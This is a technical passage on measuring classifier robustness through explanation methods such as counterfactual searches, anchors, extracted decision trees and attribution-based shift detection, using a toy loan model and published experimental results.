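Some searches find no counterfactual at all, and the assessor has to decide how to count them. Leaving them out removes what may be the most robust inputs. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, report the success rate as a result in its own right. They gave every model the same search budget and the same maximum distance, then compared pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy:

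| Dataset | Models | Accuracy gap | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Chest X-ray | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| IMDb reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Film posters and plots | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

On MNIST, the search changed the label for 65 percentage points more of the inputs in one model than in the other. However, the search moved through each model's embeddings, its internal numerical representations of the inputs, and the same maximum distance can be less restrictive in one model's embeddings than in another's. Gemou and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison by keeping the embeddings fixed and retraining only the final linear layer. The counterfactual results still changed while accuracy stayed about the same, so accuracy is a poor guide to how easily a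 prediction flips.

Gemou and colleagues use gradients and embeddings in their search, so an assessor with only query access cannot reproduce it but can still report results in the same way. They also separate "supported" flips, which end near real examples of the new class, from "unsupported" flips, which end where data are sparse. An assessor who has some data can make the same distinction by measuring the distance from each counterfactual to its nearest examples of the new class.

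Papers on "robust counterfactuals" usually study the robustness of the counterfactual rather than that of the model. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) measures the probability that a counterfactual keeps its label after someone replaces the model. It separately reports how often each method finds a valid counterfactual, which is also good practice when measuring distance to the boundary. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) measure how far a counterfactual moves when the original input changes slightly. For a linear classifier with d features and standard Gaussian noise, they prove that the expected squared movement is d − 1. This result does not depend on the size of the margin, so the measure cannot show how robust the model is, and Artelt and colleagues say they do not aim to show that.

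### Limiting which features may change

A distance alone does not explain where the model is fragile. An assessor can find out by repeating the search with some features held fixed. Hsieh and colleagues define the robustness of a feature set S as

ρ_S(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ is zero outside S.

For the loan applicant, the L2 values are:

| Features that may change | Without the disc | With the disc |
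|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| x₂ only | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| both | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The restricted radius for x₁ equals the overall radius, so the smallest change that flips the applicant's decision can be made by changing x₁ alone. Changing x₂ alone flips the decision only when x₂ reaches −1, so if the interface rejects negative values, no counterfactual exists that changes only x₂.

Searching one feature at a time is not enough. If the disc's centre were at (1.15, 1.15), the two single-feature radii would be 1 and 2, the same as without the disc, while the radius for both features together would be 0.19. For a model with 20 features, covering every single feature and every pair takes 210 searches, which is often feasible, but larger sets soon become too numerous to try.

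Hsieh and colleagues handle larger sets with Greedy-AS, an algorithm that builds a list of important features step by step. Each step measures the restricted radius for up to 5,000 random feature sets, fits a linear regression to estimate each feature's average contribution, and adds the features that contribute most. To compare this with other explanation methods, they took the top 5% to 45% of features from each method and measured, on 100 random examples, how hard the prediction was to flip when those features were fixed and when only those features could change. If a method has found the features that matter, fixing them should make the prediction harder to flip, and changing only them should make it easier. The numbers are areas under the resulting curves.

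| Method | MNIST: top features fixed (higher is better) | MNIST: only top features changed (lower is better) | ImageNet: fixed | ImageNet: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 |
| Plain gradient | 88.00 | 91.72 | 27.13 | 45.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.98 | 91.97 | 26.01 | 46.28 |
| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 |
| One feature at a time | 83.57 | 171.56 | 21.16 | 58.45 |
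| Random order | 64.44 | 193.75 | 17.98 | 56.11 |

Greedy-AS scores best, as expected, because it optimises these measures directly. On ImageNet, SHAP is hardly better than a random order on the first measure and worse than random on the second, which fits its poor record as a guide to local sensitivity. Part of the reason may be that Hsieh and colleagues filled in absent pixels with zero, the value for black in the digit images. A black pixel is then assigned no importance, even if turning it white would change the digit. The method that picks one feature at a time also does badly on the second measure, so combinations of pixels matter.

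The search can also target a particular label. For an image of a 7, Greedy-AS highlighted the empty upper left when the target was a 9, where an extra stroke would close the loop. When the target was a 2, it highlighted the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would complete the digit. These explanations show both where the prediction is fragile and which label it would change to.

Hsieh and colleagues measure each radius with projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the model's gradients, so their experiments required access to the model's internals. They suggest that attacks using only predicted labels could replace it. This would work in principle, but at 1,000 queries per feature set, a single step of Greedy-AS would take five million queries for one input. With query access alone, the method is realistic only for models with few features or for coarse groups of features.

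CERTIFAI needs only the model's predicted labels, and it can hold chosen features fixed while it searches for counterfactuals. Sharma and colleagues used this to look for unfairness in a model that predicts income from census data. For one person with an unfavourable prediction, the fitness of the best counterfactual was 0.63 with race fixed and 0.87 with race free to change. Fitness is one over distance, so the distance to the nearest counterfactual found fell from 1.59 to 1.15 when race could change. For another person, fitness was 0.81 in both cases. The first result suggests that the model relies on race near that person, but the search may have done worse in the run with race fixed. Restoring the original race in the counterfactual that changes it, then querying the model again, would help to settle this. If the original label doesn't return, the change of race was unnecessary.

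The same check is useful for any counterfactual that changes many features. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) points out that CERTIFAI minimises distance but not the number of features changed. Restoring features to their original values one at a time, and keeping each restoration that preserves the new label, gives a shorter explanation. With the distance measures used for tabular data, it also tightens the bound.

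### When a counterfactual is also an adversarial example

Sharma and colleagues treat every counterfactual as an adversarial example. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that this is a mistake because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. He imagines a classifier that is always right. An image of a 3 would still have a counterfactual, the nearest image that the classifier labels 9, but there would be no adversarial examples because the classifier never mislabels an image.

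A smaller difference, he adds, is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

In one of his examples, a bank's model uses both salary and number of pets. If an applicant would get the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan, that is a counterfactual, and the new decision may well be correct. An applicant who gets the loan by claiming two extra pets has fooled the model. In the toy loan model, suppose again that the linear rule is correct everywhere. The model then correctly declines an applicant just beyond (0.2, 0.6) but wrongly declines one just inside the disc. Both are counterfactuals for the applicant at (1, 1) if "close" is loosely defined, but only the one in the disc reveals an error.

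Freiesleben also explains why people confuse the two. Real images of different classes are far apart, and most of the space between them is unlike anything the model has seen. A tiny change that flips the model's label for an image therefore almost always produces an error. In tabular data with a few meaningful features, a small change often alters the correct answer too. He concludes that using counterfactuals to measure robustness, as Sharma and colleagues do, "will not work for tabular data scenarios".

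This claim is too strong if robustness means how easily the model's label changes, because counterfactual distance bounds that on any kind of data. But he is right that a low score on tabular data does not show that the model is easy to fool, since the applicants may be borderline cases. To tell the difference, someone has to judge the correct label of each counterfactual, which queries to the model cannot provide.

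The search algorithms themselves are often nearly the same. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared a standard counterfactual method, which they call SCFE, with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. SCFE minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ d(x, x′),

where f is the model's score, s is the target score and λ sets the penalty for distance. For a linear score with weights w, squared L2 distance and a target of zero, the solution is the change

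δ = −f(x) w / (λ + ‖w‖²).

DeepFool's change is −f(x) w / ‖w‖². The distance between the two points is therefore the distance to the boundary times λ / (λ + ‖w‖²), which shrinks to zero as λ does. The Carlini–Wagner attack moves in the same direction and gives the same point with a suitable setting. For the loan applicant, all three methods can reach (0.2, 0.6), and all three miss the disc.

(Pawelczyk and colleagues say that the solutions coincide when λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), but this seems to be a slip. In the loan model it leaves the applicant with a score of 0.4, which is still an approval. Their conclusion survives if λ is close to zero.)

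They also prove upper bounds on the distance between the solutions for other settings. The bounds are tighter when the input's score is close to the target. Another result covers a counterfactual method (C-CHVAE) and an attack (NAE), which both search the internal space of a generative model so that the inputs they find resemble real data. If both methods use the same generator and may change every feature, they solve the same problem. Their solutions differ by at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances they search in the internal space and L is the generator's Lipschitz constant.

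Pawelczyk and colleagues checked the bounds on three datasets about income, bail and credit, and found no violations. They also compared which features each method changed most. For neural networks on the income and bail data, the rank correlation was 0.92 to 0.97 between SCFE and the two gradient-based attacks, and 0.98 to 1.00 between the two generative methods. Between these two groups of methods, it was only 0.63 to 0.74. Which features a method changes depends mostly on whether its search has to stay near real data, and little on whether it was designed as an explanation or an attack.

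An assessor can use any good attack as a counterfactual search, and a stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Requiring counterfactuals to look like real data can only increase the measured distance, so it would make the model look safer against an attacker than it is.

### Letting the radius vary with the data

The common practice of testing every input at one fixed radius r can also penalize a model for correct changes of label. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give the example of two data points less than r apart whose correct labels differ. A classifier that labels both correctly fails the robustness test at both, because each has a differently labelled point within r. A classifier that gives every input the same label fails only at the one it mislabels, so the test rates it as more robust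 even though it is wrong on half the data.

A small radius avoids this but can be too lenient elsewhere. In their second example, the data points are at (−1, 0.9), (−1, 1.1), (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), and the correct label depends on whether the second coordinate is above 1. The left-hand pair allows a radius of at most 0.1. The gap on the right is more than five times as wide, yet a boundary close to (1, 0.9) and one through the middle of the gap both pass a test at radius 0.1.

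Chowdhury and Urner set a separate radius for each example. The radius is the distance to the nearest example with a different correct label, multiplied by a constant c. If c is at most ½, balls around examples with different labels never overlap, so the test never requires two labels for the same point. The model passes at an example if it gives the correct label throughout the ball. Because it is impossible to query every point in the ball, they suggest checking a random sample.

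The idea grew out of work on surrogate models. In *Novel Examination of Interpretable Surrogates and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, Chowdhury (2021) describes fitting small decision trees around individual inputs and finding that the opaque model's decision boundary often ran very close to the data. This raised the question of when it is justified for the label to change so close to an input.

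Two loan applicants show why a varying radius helps. The usual applicant, at (1, 1), has a radius of 0.18 because of the disc. The second, at (0.1, 0.85), is only 0.022 from the linear boundary, where the decision should change. Any fixed radius large enough to flag the first applicant also flags the second, whom the model treats correctly, and a radius of 0.1 flags only the second.

Suppose the assessor has correctly labelled records in which the declined applicants nearest to the first and second applicants are at (0.2, 0.55) and (0.06, 0.83) respectively. With c = ½, the radii to test are 0.46 and 0.022. The first applicant fails because of the disc, and the second passes. Dividing each robustness radius by the distance to the nearest declined record gives a similar result, about 0.20 for the first applicant and 0.50 for the second. CERTIFAI's normalised score cannot produce this result,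 because it divides every distance in a dataset by the same number.

The method depends heavily on the data. If the nearest declined record to the second applicant were at (0.05, 0.8) instead, the test radius would rise to 0.035 and the correct linear rule would fail the test. Sparse records therefore make correct models look fragile, though a smaller c reduces this problem somewhat. Random sampling is also an unreliable way to check a ball. For the first applicant, 1,000 random points in the ball would miss the disc about 15% of the time, so it makes sense to add a counterfactual search restricted to the ball.

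Many assessors have no correct labels. They can still find the nearest record that the model labels differently, which takes one query per record and gives an upper bound on the radius before any search begins. But the model's labels cannot replace correct labels in this test, because the model's mistakes would then affect the radius.

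## Using rules and decision trees to map stable regions and changes in the data

A rule or a decision tree describes whole regions in which the label mostly stays the same, whereas a counterfactual marks one point where it changes. An assessor can use these regions to see which features keep a prediction stable, and compare them before and after a change in the population. But the figures reported for a region are averages over some distribution of inputs, so a small defect inside it can go unnoticed.

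### Anchors as robustness claims

An anchor is an if-then rule that the input satisfies and that almost fixes the model's label, whatever the other features are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give an example from a model that predicts whether a loan will go bad: if the borrower's FICO credit score is at most 649, the model predicts a bad loan. Each rule A comes with two numbers. For inputs z drawn from a distribution D,

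precision(A) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A ]

coverage(A) = Pr[ z satisfies A ].

Precision is one minus a local failure rate, with D restricted to inputs that satisfy the rule. If an anchor has 95% precision, an input drawn from D that satisfies the rule has at least a 95% chance of getting the same label as x.

Nobody can calculate the precision of an opaque model exactly, so the search requires only that it reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Among the rules that pass, it prefers the one with the largest coverage. *MAnchors* (2025), a method for speeding up the search by reusing earlier rules, keeps this definition. The original search goes as follows:

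1. Start with an empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one more condition that x meets.
3. Sample inputs that satisfy each candidate, query the model, and keep an upper and a lower confidence limit on each candidate's precision. An algorithm called KL-LUCB spends further samples on the leading candidate and its most promising rival until their limits separate, give or take a tolerance ε.
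4. Keep the best B candidates and repeat from step 2. Return the rule with the largest coverage whose lower limit is above τ.

Ribeiro and colleagues used τ = 0.95, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and B = 10, and each search took a few seconds to a few minutes. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default implementation for text looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to have more of it.

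The meaning of the precision depends on D. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features in the rule fixed and take the rest of the row from a validation dataset, so the precision applies to people similar to those in the data. For text, they swap the words outside the rule for similar ones with the same grammatical role. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes an implementation that replaces those words with a placeholder for an unknown word. An anchor with 95% precision from that implementation applies to sentences containing these placeholders, so it may be a poor guide to how the model handles typing errors or paraphrases.

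### What the other 5% can hide

Take the loan model again, with past applicants spread evenly from 0 to 2.1 on both features. For the approved applicant at (1, 1), here are three rules and what they are worth:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.3% | 100% |
| x₁ above 0.04 | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| x₁ above 0.5 | 99.96% | 76.2% |

With a threshold of 95%, the search would select the second rule over the third because it covers more applicants. But the second rule is barely informative, because the model approves 94.3% of all applicants. An assessor should always report this base rate next to an anchor's precision. Nearly all the failures under the second rule are ordinary declines among applicants with low values of both features. The disc accounts for about one failure in 170.

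The third rule has high precision, but it still contains the disc, 0.18 from the applicant. Even if the disc were much larger, with a radius of 0.23 and its centre at (1.24, 1), the rule's precision would be just over 95%, yet the disc's edge would be only 0.01 from the applicant. So a rule can have 95% precision when the robustness radius is almost zero. The failures could also all belong to one group of people. If 5% of the applicants who satisfy a rule are self-employed, the model could decline every one of them and the rule could still have 95% precision.

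More samples make the estimate more certain but don't remove this problem. In a simple test with a fixed number of samples, 59 matching labels in a row establish 95% precision with 95% confidence. For the third rule, there is only a 2% chance that any of 59 samples lands in the disc. A threshold of 99.9% would require about 3,000 matching labels, and the rule's true precision exceeds that too. However, there is a 67% chance that at least one of 3,000 samples lands in the disc, so the assessor should save the label of every query, as with SHAP.

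### How anchors perform on real models

Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for three kinds of model on data about income, repeat offending and lending, then applied each rule to people in a separate test set. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, close to or above the 95% target. When they applied LIME's linear explanations to the same people regardless of distance, precision was between 65.7% and 81.0%. The anchors achieved their higher precision by being narrow, with the average rule covering between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test set. The neural network on the repeat-offending data had both the lowest precision and the lowest coverage. An anchor with a single strong condition can have reasonable coverage. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) shows a one-condition anchor for predicted death in health records with precision 0.96 and coverage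 0.22, though it gives no information about the model's predictions for the other 78% of records.

A long anchor is weak evidence that a prediction is not robust. In one example, a model placed a man in the higher income group with a probability of 0.57, and the anchor needed nine of his twelve features because almost any change to his record altered the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that rare classes can also produce long anchors, so a long anchor is a reason to search for a nearby counterfactual but does not establish fragility by itself.

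Anchors can also reveal that a prediction is too stable. When a system that answers questions about pictures was asked which animal one photograph featured, it correctly said "dog". The anchor was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked which floor or which toenail the picture showed. This system would look very robust if it were judged only by how rarely its answer changes.

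### Extracting a decision tree

An anchor describes the surroundings of one prediction. To map the whole input space, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fit a decision tree to the opaque model's answers. An ordinary tree learner divides a fixed dataset again and again, so the deeper branches rest on a handful of examples. Their algorithm generates new ones:

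1. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training inputs.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf, labelled with the model's most common answer.
3. For each leaf, draw n new inputs from the mixture that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, and query the model on them.
4. Find the condition "feature i is at most t" that best separates the labels, and split the leaf with the largest gain. Stop at a chosen size, or when no split helps.

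The gain is the reduction in Gini impurity, weighted by the leaf's share of all inputs. A leaf's Gini impurity is 1 − Σ p_y², where p_y is the share of its samples with label y. These trees matched the opaque model better than trees from CART, a standard learner, on all twelve benchmark problems. On the classification problems F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, improved by 0.003 to 0.082.

Each leaf is a box in the input space with one label, so the tree's thresholds are hypotheses about where the stable regions end. Querying the model once on each side of a threshold tests whether the label changes there. The label may not hold throughout a leaf, however. Suppose one leaf contains every loan applicant with x₁ above 0.5. If 1,000 samples are spread evenly over that leaf, there is a 69% chance that none lands in the disc where the label differs. The algorithm then stops, because no split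 would improve the tree. Even if a sample does land there, isolating the disc takes four splits, each with a tiny gain.

Trees are better at finding conditions under which a model uses a suspicious feature. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who may have helped them to lower their risk. The pattern was present in the forest as well as in the tree, and it could easily fail in a place where people visit doctors for different reasons. None of the features involved was in the forest's top 40 by overall influence, so a global importance ranking would have missed it. (The forest was a poor predictor, with an F1 of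 0.24, so this is an example of what a tree can reveal and not of a typical clinical model.)

In another test, the tree for a controller that balances a pole on a cart depended on the cart's position, which should be irrelevant. The simulation always started the cart in a similar place. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the controller might fail if the cart started elsewhere, but they did not report testing this.

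### Similar trees from different data

If a tree maps a model's behaviour on a population, comparing two trees might reveal that the population has changed. Chowdhury tested this idea with three synthetic datasets, each with two features, two labels and 5,000 points in a 10 × 10 square. All three used the same labelling rule and differed only in the density of points in different parts of the square. She trained a tree directly on each dataset, without an opaque model.

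The trees from datasets A and B split first on different features, so they reflected the shift between those two datasets. But dataset C, whose points were distributed differently from both, produced a tree almost identical to B's. The features' importance scores followed the splits and were no more informative. Matching trees therefore do not rule out a shift, though this one case does not show how often this happens. It can happen because points can move within a leaf without changing the best splits, which leaves the tree unchanged.

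Extracted trees can also differ when the data has not shifted. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest with the same settings and compared them in pairs. Only 52% of corresponding nodes matched with 2,000 samples per node, and 67% matched with 20,000. An assessor who compares trees from two populations should therefore first measure how much trees from a single population vary. Comparing the two sets of inputs directly is simpler and avoids this problem.

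### Where a tree is faithful

Chowdhury next used decision trees as surrogates. She trained a neural network on each of six public and four synthetic datasets, then extracted trees from the networks with the method of Bastani and colleagues, using 2,000 new samples per node. The samples came from a Gaussian mixture fitted to the data, a uniform distribution over the features' ranges, or an equal mix of the two. She then measured how often each tree agreed with its network on the original test data and on new samples from all three sources.

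The trees agreed with the network most often when they were trained and tested on the same distribution. Trees trained on the Gaussian samples often did badly on the uniform ones, which include many inputs unlike the original data. Training on uniform samples let a tree cover a wider range of inputs but could make it less accurate on the original data. Trees trained on the half-and-half mixture did well on both for many datasets, though not all. Larger trees agreed with the network more often but were harder to read.

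Some of these comparisons rest on few test cases. For the Iris flowers, the trees from the Gaussian and mixed samples agreed with the network on 97.8% of the original test data. With 30 test flowers and three runs, that is 88 cases out of 90, so a change in one case would move the figure by about one percentage point. The general pattern across ten datasets is more convincing than any single figure. For robustness work, that pattern means a tree trained on ordinary applicants is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with unusual ones.

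Her last experiment with trees was the local one that led to her work on varying radii. She trained a small network on two-dimensional, S-shaped data. Around selected points, some close to the network's decision boundary, she drew 100 new samples in a ball, labelled them with the network and fitted a tree. A point in a uniformly labelled area gave a tree with a single node, and a point in a vulnerable area gave a larger one. The trees described the network's behaviour around these points well. Their splits also indicated which features to change, which a count of label changes would not show.

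This illustration used two features and a few selected points. A one-node tree means only that all 100 samples had the same label, which puts the local failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. For the loan applicant and a ball of radius 0.3, sampling would produce a one-node tree 64% of the time despite the disc. In an image with thousands of pixels, random samples would usually miss even a close boundary. A tree's size also doesn't measure the distance to a boundary, because a tree needs many splits to approximate a sloping boundary but only one split for a boundary parallel to an axis, however near it is.

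### Surrogates that survive a shift

When features are correlated, a surrogate can match a model's predictions perfectly and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the data. If the model uses only x₂ and the surrogate uses only x₁, they agree on every input until the population changes and the two features differ.

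Their method, ROPE, fits the surrogate g to do well under the worst shift in a chosen set Δ:

minimise over g: max over δ in Δ of the average loss between g(x + δ) and f(x + δ).

Here the whole population moves by the same δ. This is hard to optimise, so ROPE lets each input have its own worst δ, which gives an upper bound on the loss. The set Δ limits both the L1 and L-infinity norms of δ. If the resulting average loss, measured as an absolute difference, is at most ε, then moving any single feature by an allowed amount changes the outputs of the surrogate and the model by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. This guarantee is closer to what an assessor wants than ordinary fidelity.

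For surrogates made of rules, ROPE samples several shifts and keeps the worst one, which requires only queries to the opaque model. For linear surrogates, it follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss contains the opaque model's output, so an assessor with only query access would have to estimate or ignore part of that gradient.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on a five-layer neural network and three datasets, which covered defendants in two states, pupils in two school districts and patients in two counties. They built each explanation from one of the two groups in a dataset and measured its agreement with the network on both. MUSE is an earlier method that explains a whole model with nested rules.

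| Surrogate | Bail: same group → other group | School: same → other | Health: same → other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

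The version with several rule sets had the highest agreement in every column, both before and after the shift. The size of the drop is a bad measure by itself, as the single logistic model shows. Its agreement did not drop on the school data, but it had agreed with the network only 57% of the time before the shift, on a task with yes-or-no labels.

A surrogate can continue to match the model after a shift even if the model's accuracy drops, because these scores compare the surrogate with the model and never with the correct answers. If a model labels every animal in snow a wolf, a surrogate with the same rule will match it perfectly in summer, when both are wrong. The surrogate's accuracy can differ from the model's by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree, so a faithful surrogate will be inaccurate whenever the model is. The terminology makes this easy to miss. In a catalogue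 of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, a surrogate is "robust" when its agreement with the model changes little after small changes to the inputs.

### Do explanations reveal misleading correlations?

A model can rely on a feature that happens to correlate with the correct label in its training data, as snow did with wolves. Test accuracy often fails to reveal this because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, validation and test data usually contain the same correlation. Many people hope that explanations will reveal the problem instead.

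Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such features in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Some networks learned to associate one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, while others did not use these signals. They then gave both kinds of network images with the tag and measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag (1 means identical):

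| Method | Hand: uses tag / ignores it | Knee: uses / ignores | Dogs: uses / ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network ignores it. For dogs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag more when the network ignored it. An assessor therefore learns little from seeing the tag highlighted. The background blur was even harder to reveal, and none of the four methods did it well. If the image contains no tag, no map can highlight it, so someone who does not suspect the tag may never see the problem.

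They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Without any explanation, the median rating for a defective model was 4. Among people who had not been warned about misleading signals, those who saw SmoothGrad maps or one of two other kinds of explanation gave it a median of 3, which is lower, as it should be, but not a rejection. Among those who had been warned, only the users of TCAV, which measures reliance on a concept that the user names in advance, clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2.

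All four attribution methods in the table use gradients, so these results may not hold for methods that only query the model. Work on sound suggests that such methods may have the same weakness. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings so that an emotion classifier would learn to use them. The explanations located the coughs well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, in a recording shown for comparison, the explanation for a model trained on clean data also gave the cough some importance. That model may really have been sensitive to a noise that was rare in its training data. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions reflect how prominent a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

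*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works across all types of explanation and concludes, more optimistically, that some explanations may detect unknown misleading correlations. Like Adebayo and colleagues, though, it compares explanations from models with and without the flaw, and an assessor normally has only the model being assessed.

For someone with query access, the most useful part of the study by Adebayo and colleagues may be its test of whether a network used the tag. They pasted the tag onto images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the tag's class. They classed a network as defective if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. The fraction that moved is a local failure rate for one deliberate change. Measuring it requires no explanation, but someone has to think of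 trying the tag.

Recent systems automate the search for such ideas. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, isolate the audio segments that explain a classifier's decisions, use language models to describe them, and list the concepts that recur. A person then judges the list, which in one case revealed that a classifier used laughter to predict applause.

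*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) goes beyond listing concepts and tests whether a model relies on them. It studies models that decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of "never", and writes each as a small program that returns true or false. Statistical tests keep only the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits sentences to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and comparing the opaque model's probabilities before and after the edit shows whether it relied on the pattern. Of ten patterns, this test confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a related model, on six, although both were trained on the same data. On a sentiment task, it confirmed none. A correlation in the data is therefore a reason to test a model, but it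 doesn't prove that the model uses it.

When an input contains several patterns, the editor removes them together by default, so Ravuru and Srivastava may attribute one pattern's effect to another. Removing the patterns one at a time would separate their effects but require more edits.

### Comparing attributions to detect a shift

An assessor with unlabelled data from a new population can compare how the model uses its features on the new data and the old. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) computes SHAP values for both sets and trains a simple classifier to tell from those values which set an input came from. If the classifier's AUC on held-out inputs is about 0.5, it cannot distinguish the two sets. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's weights show which features' SHAP values differ. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions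 Distributions* (2025) uses the same test to monitor deployed models.

Comparing attributions ignores changes in features that the model does not use, which a direct comparison of inputs would flag. It can also detect changes that cancel out in the predictions. Take a model that returns x₁ + x₂, with x₁ spread evenly from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 2. If the two ranges swap, the predictions keep the same distribution, but the attributions for both features change.

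In another example, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on the product x₁x₂ and raised the correlation between the two features from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each feature alone found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. But for a product of two independent features with mean zero, each SHAP value is half the prediction, so comparing the predictions would have worked too, as it does in their own summary of the methods. For a linear model, interventional SHAP values are the inputs, shifted and multiplied by the weights, so the method's only advantage over comparing the inputs is that it drops the unused features.

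Using real data from California in 2014, they trained a model to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, then applied the detector to 2018 data from across the United States. California had changed least and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly in how the model used citizenship status. This ranking is plausible and helps show where the model needs fresh labels, but it does not show that the model is less accurate in Puerto Rico.

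Mougan and colleagues say that the method cannot predict a loss of accuracy. In the example with the swapped ranges, the correct answer is still x₁ + x₂, so the detector raises an alarm even though the model is just as accurate as before. Missing a real loss of accuracy is more dangerous. If a recession makes the same kinds of borrower less likely to repay, the inputs, predictions and attributions do not change, so the detector raises no alarm. The lender can discover that its model has stopped working only from new repayment records.

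## Testing the estimate with direct queries

An assessor can test an explanation-based estimate of the local failure rate or the robustness radius by querying the model directly. Random sampling measures the failure rate well unless failures are very rare. The radius is harder to measure because a counterfactual search gives only an upper bound. A lower bound requires an assumption about how fast the model's score can change, which queries alone cannot confirm.

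### Counting failures in random samples

Suppose the assessor tests n changes to an input, drawn independently from the stated distribution D. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. So an assessor who sees no failures in n queries can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, the limit is 0.3% after 1,000 queries with no failures, and lowering it to one in 100,000 requires 300,000 such queries.

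On the loan model, 28% of 1,000-query runs miss the disc. The limit they give is still correct, because the true rate over the square of side 1 is 0.13%, but these runs don't show that the square has no defect.

The limit holds only if the assessor fixes n in advance and reports every run. Someone who repeats the 1,000-query test until it finds no failures will need only three or four attempts on average. The assessor also needs a looser limit when testing many inputs. For the limits to hold for 100 applicants at once with 95% confidence, the assessor has to use 7.6/n instead of 3/n.

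If any samples fail, the fraction that fail estimates the failure rate p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) for n samples. Reducing that error to a tenth of p takes about 100/p queries, or 80,000 for the loan applicant. About 100 of those queries would return declines, all with x₁ between 1.18 and 1.22 and x₂ between 0.98 and 1.02. Because there are only two features, the assessor can locate the defect from these failures without an explanation method.

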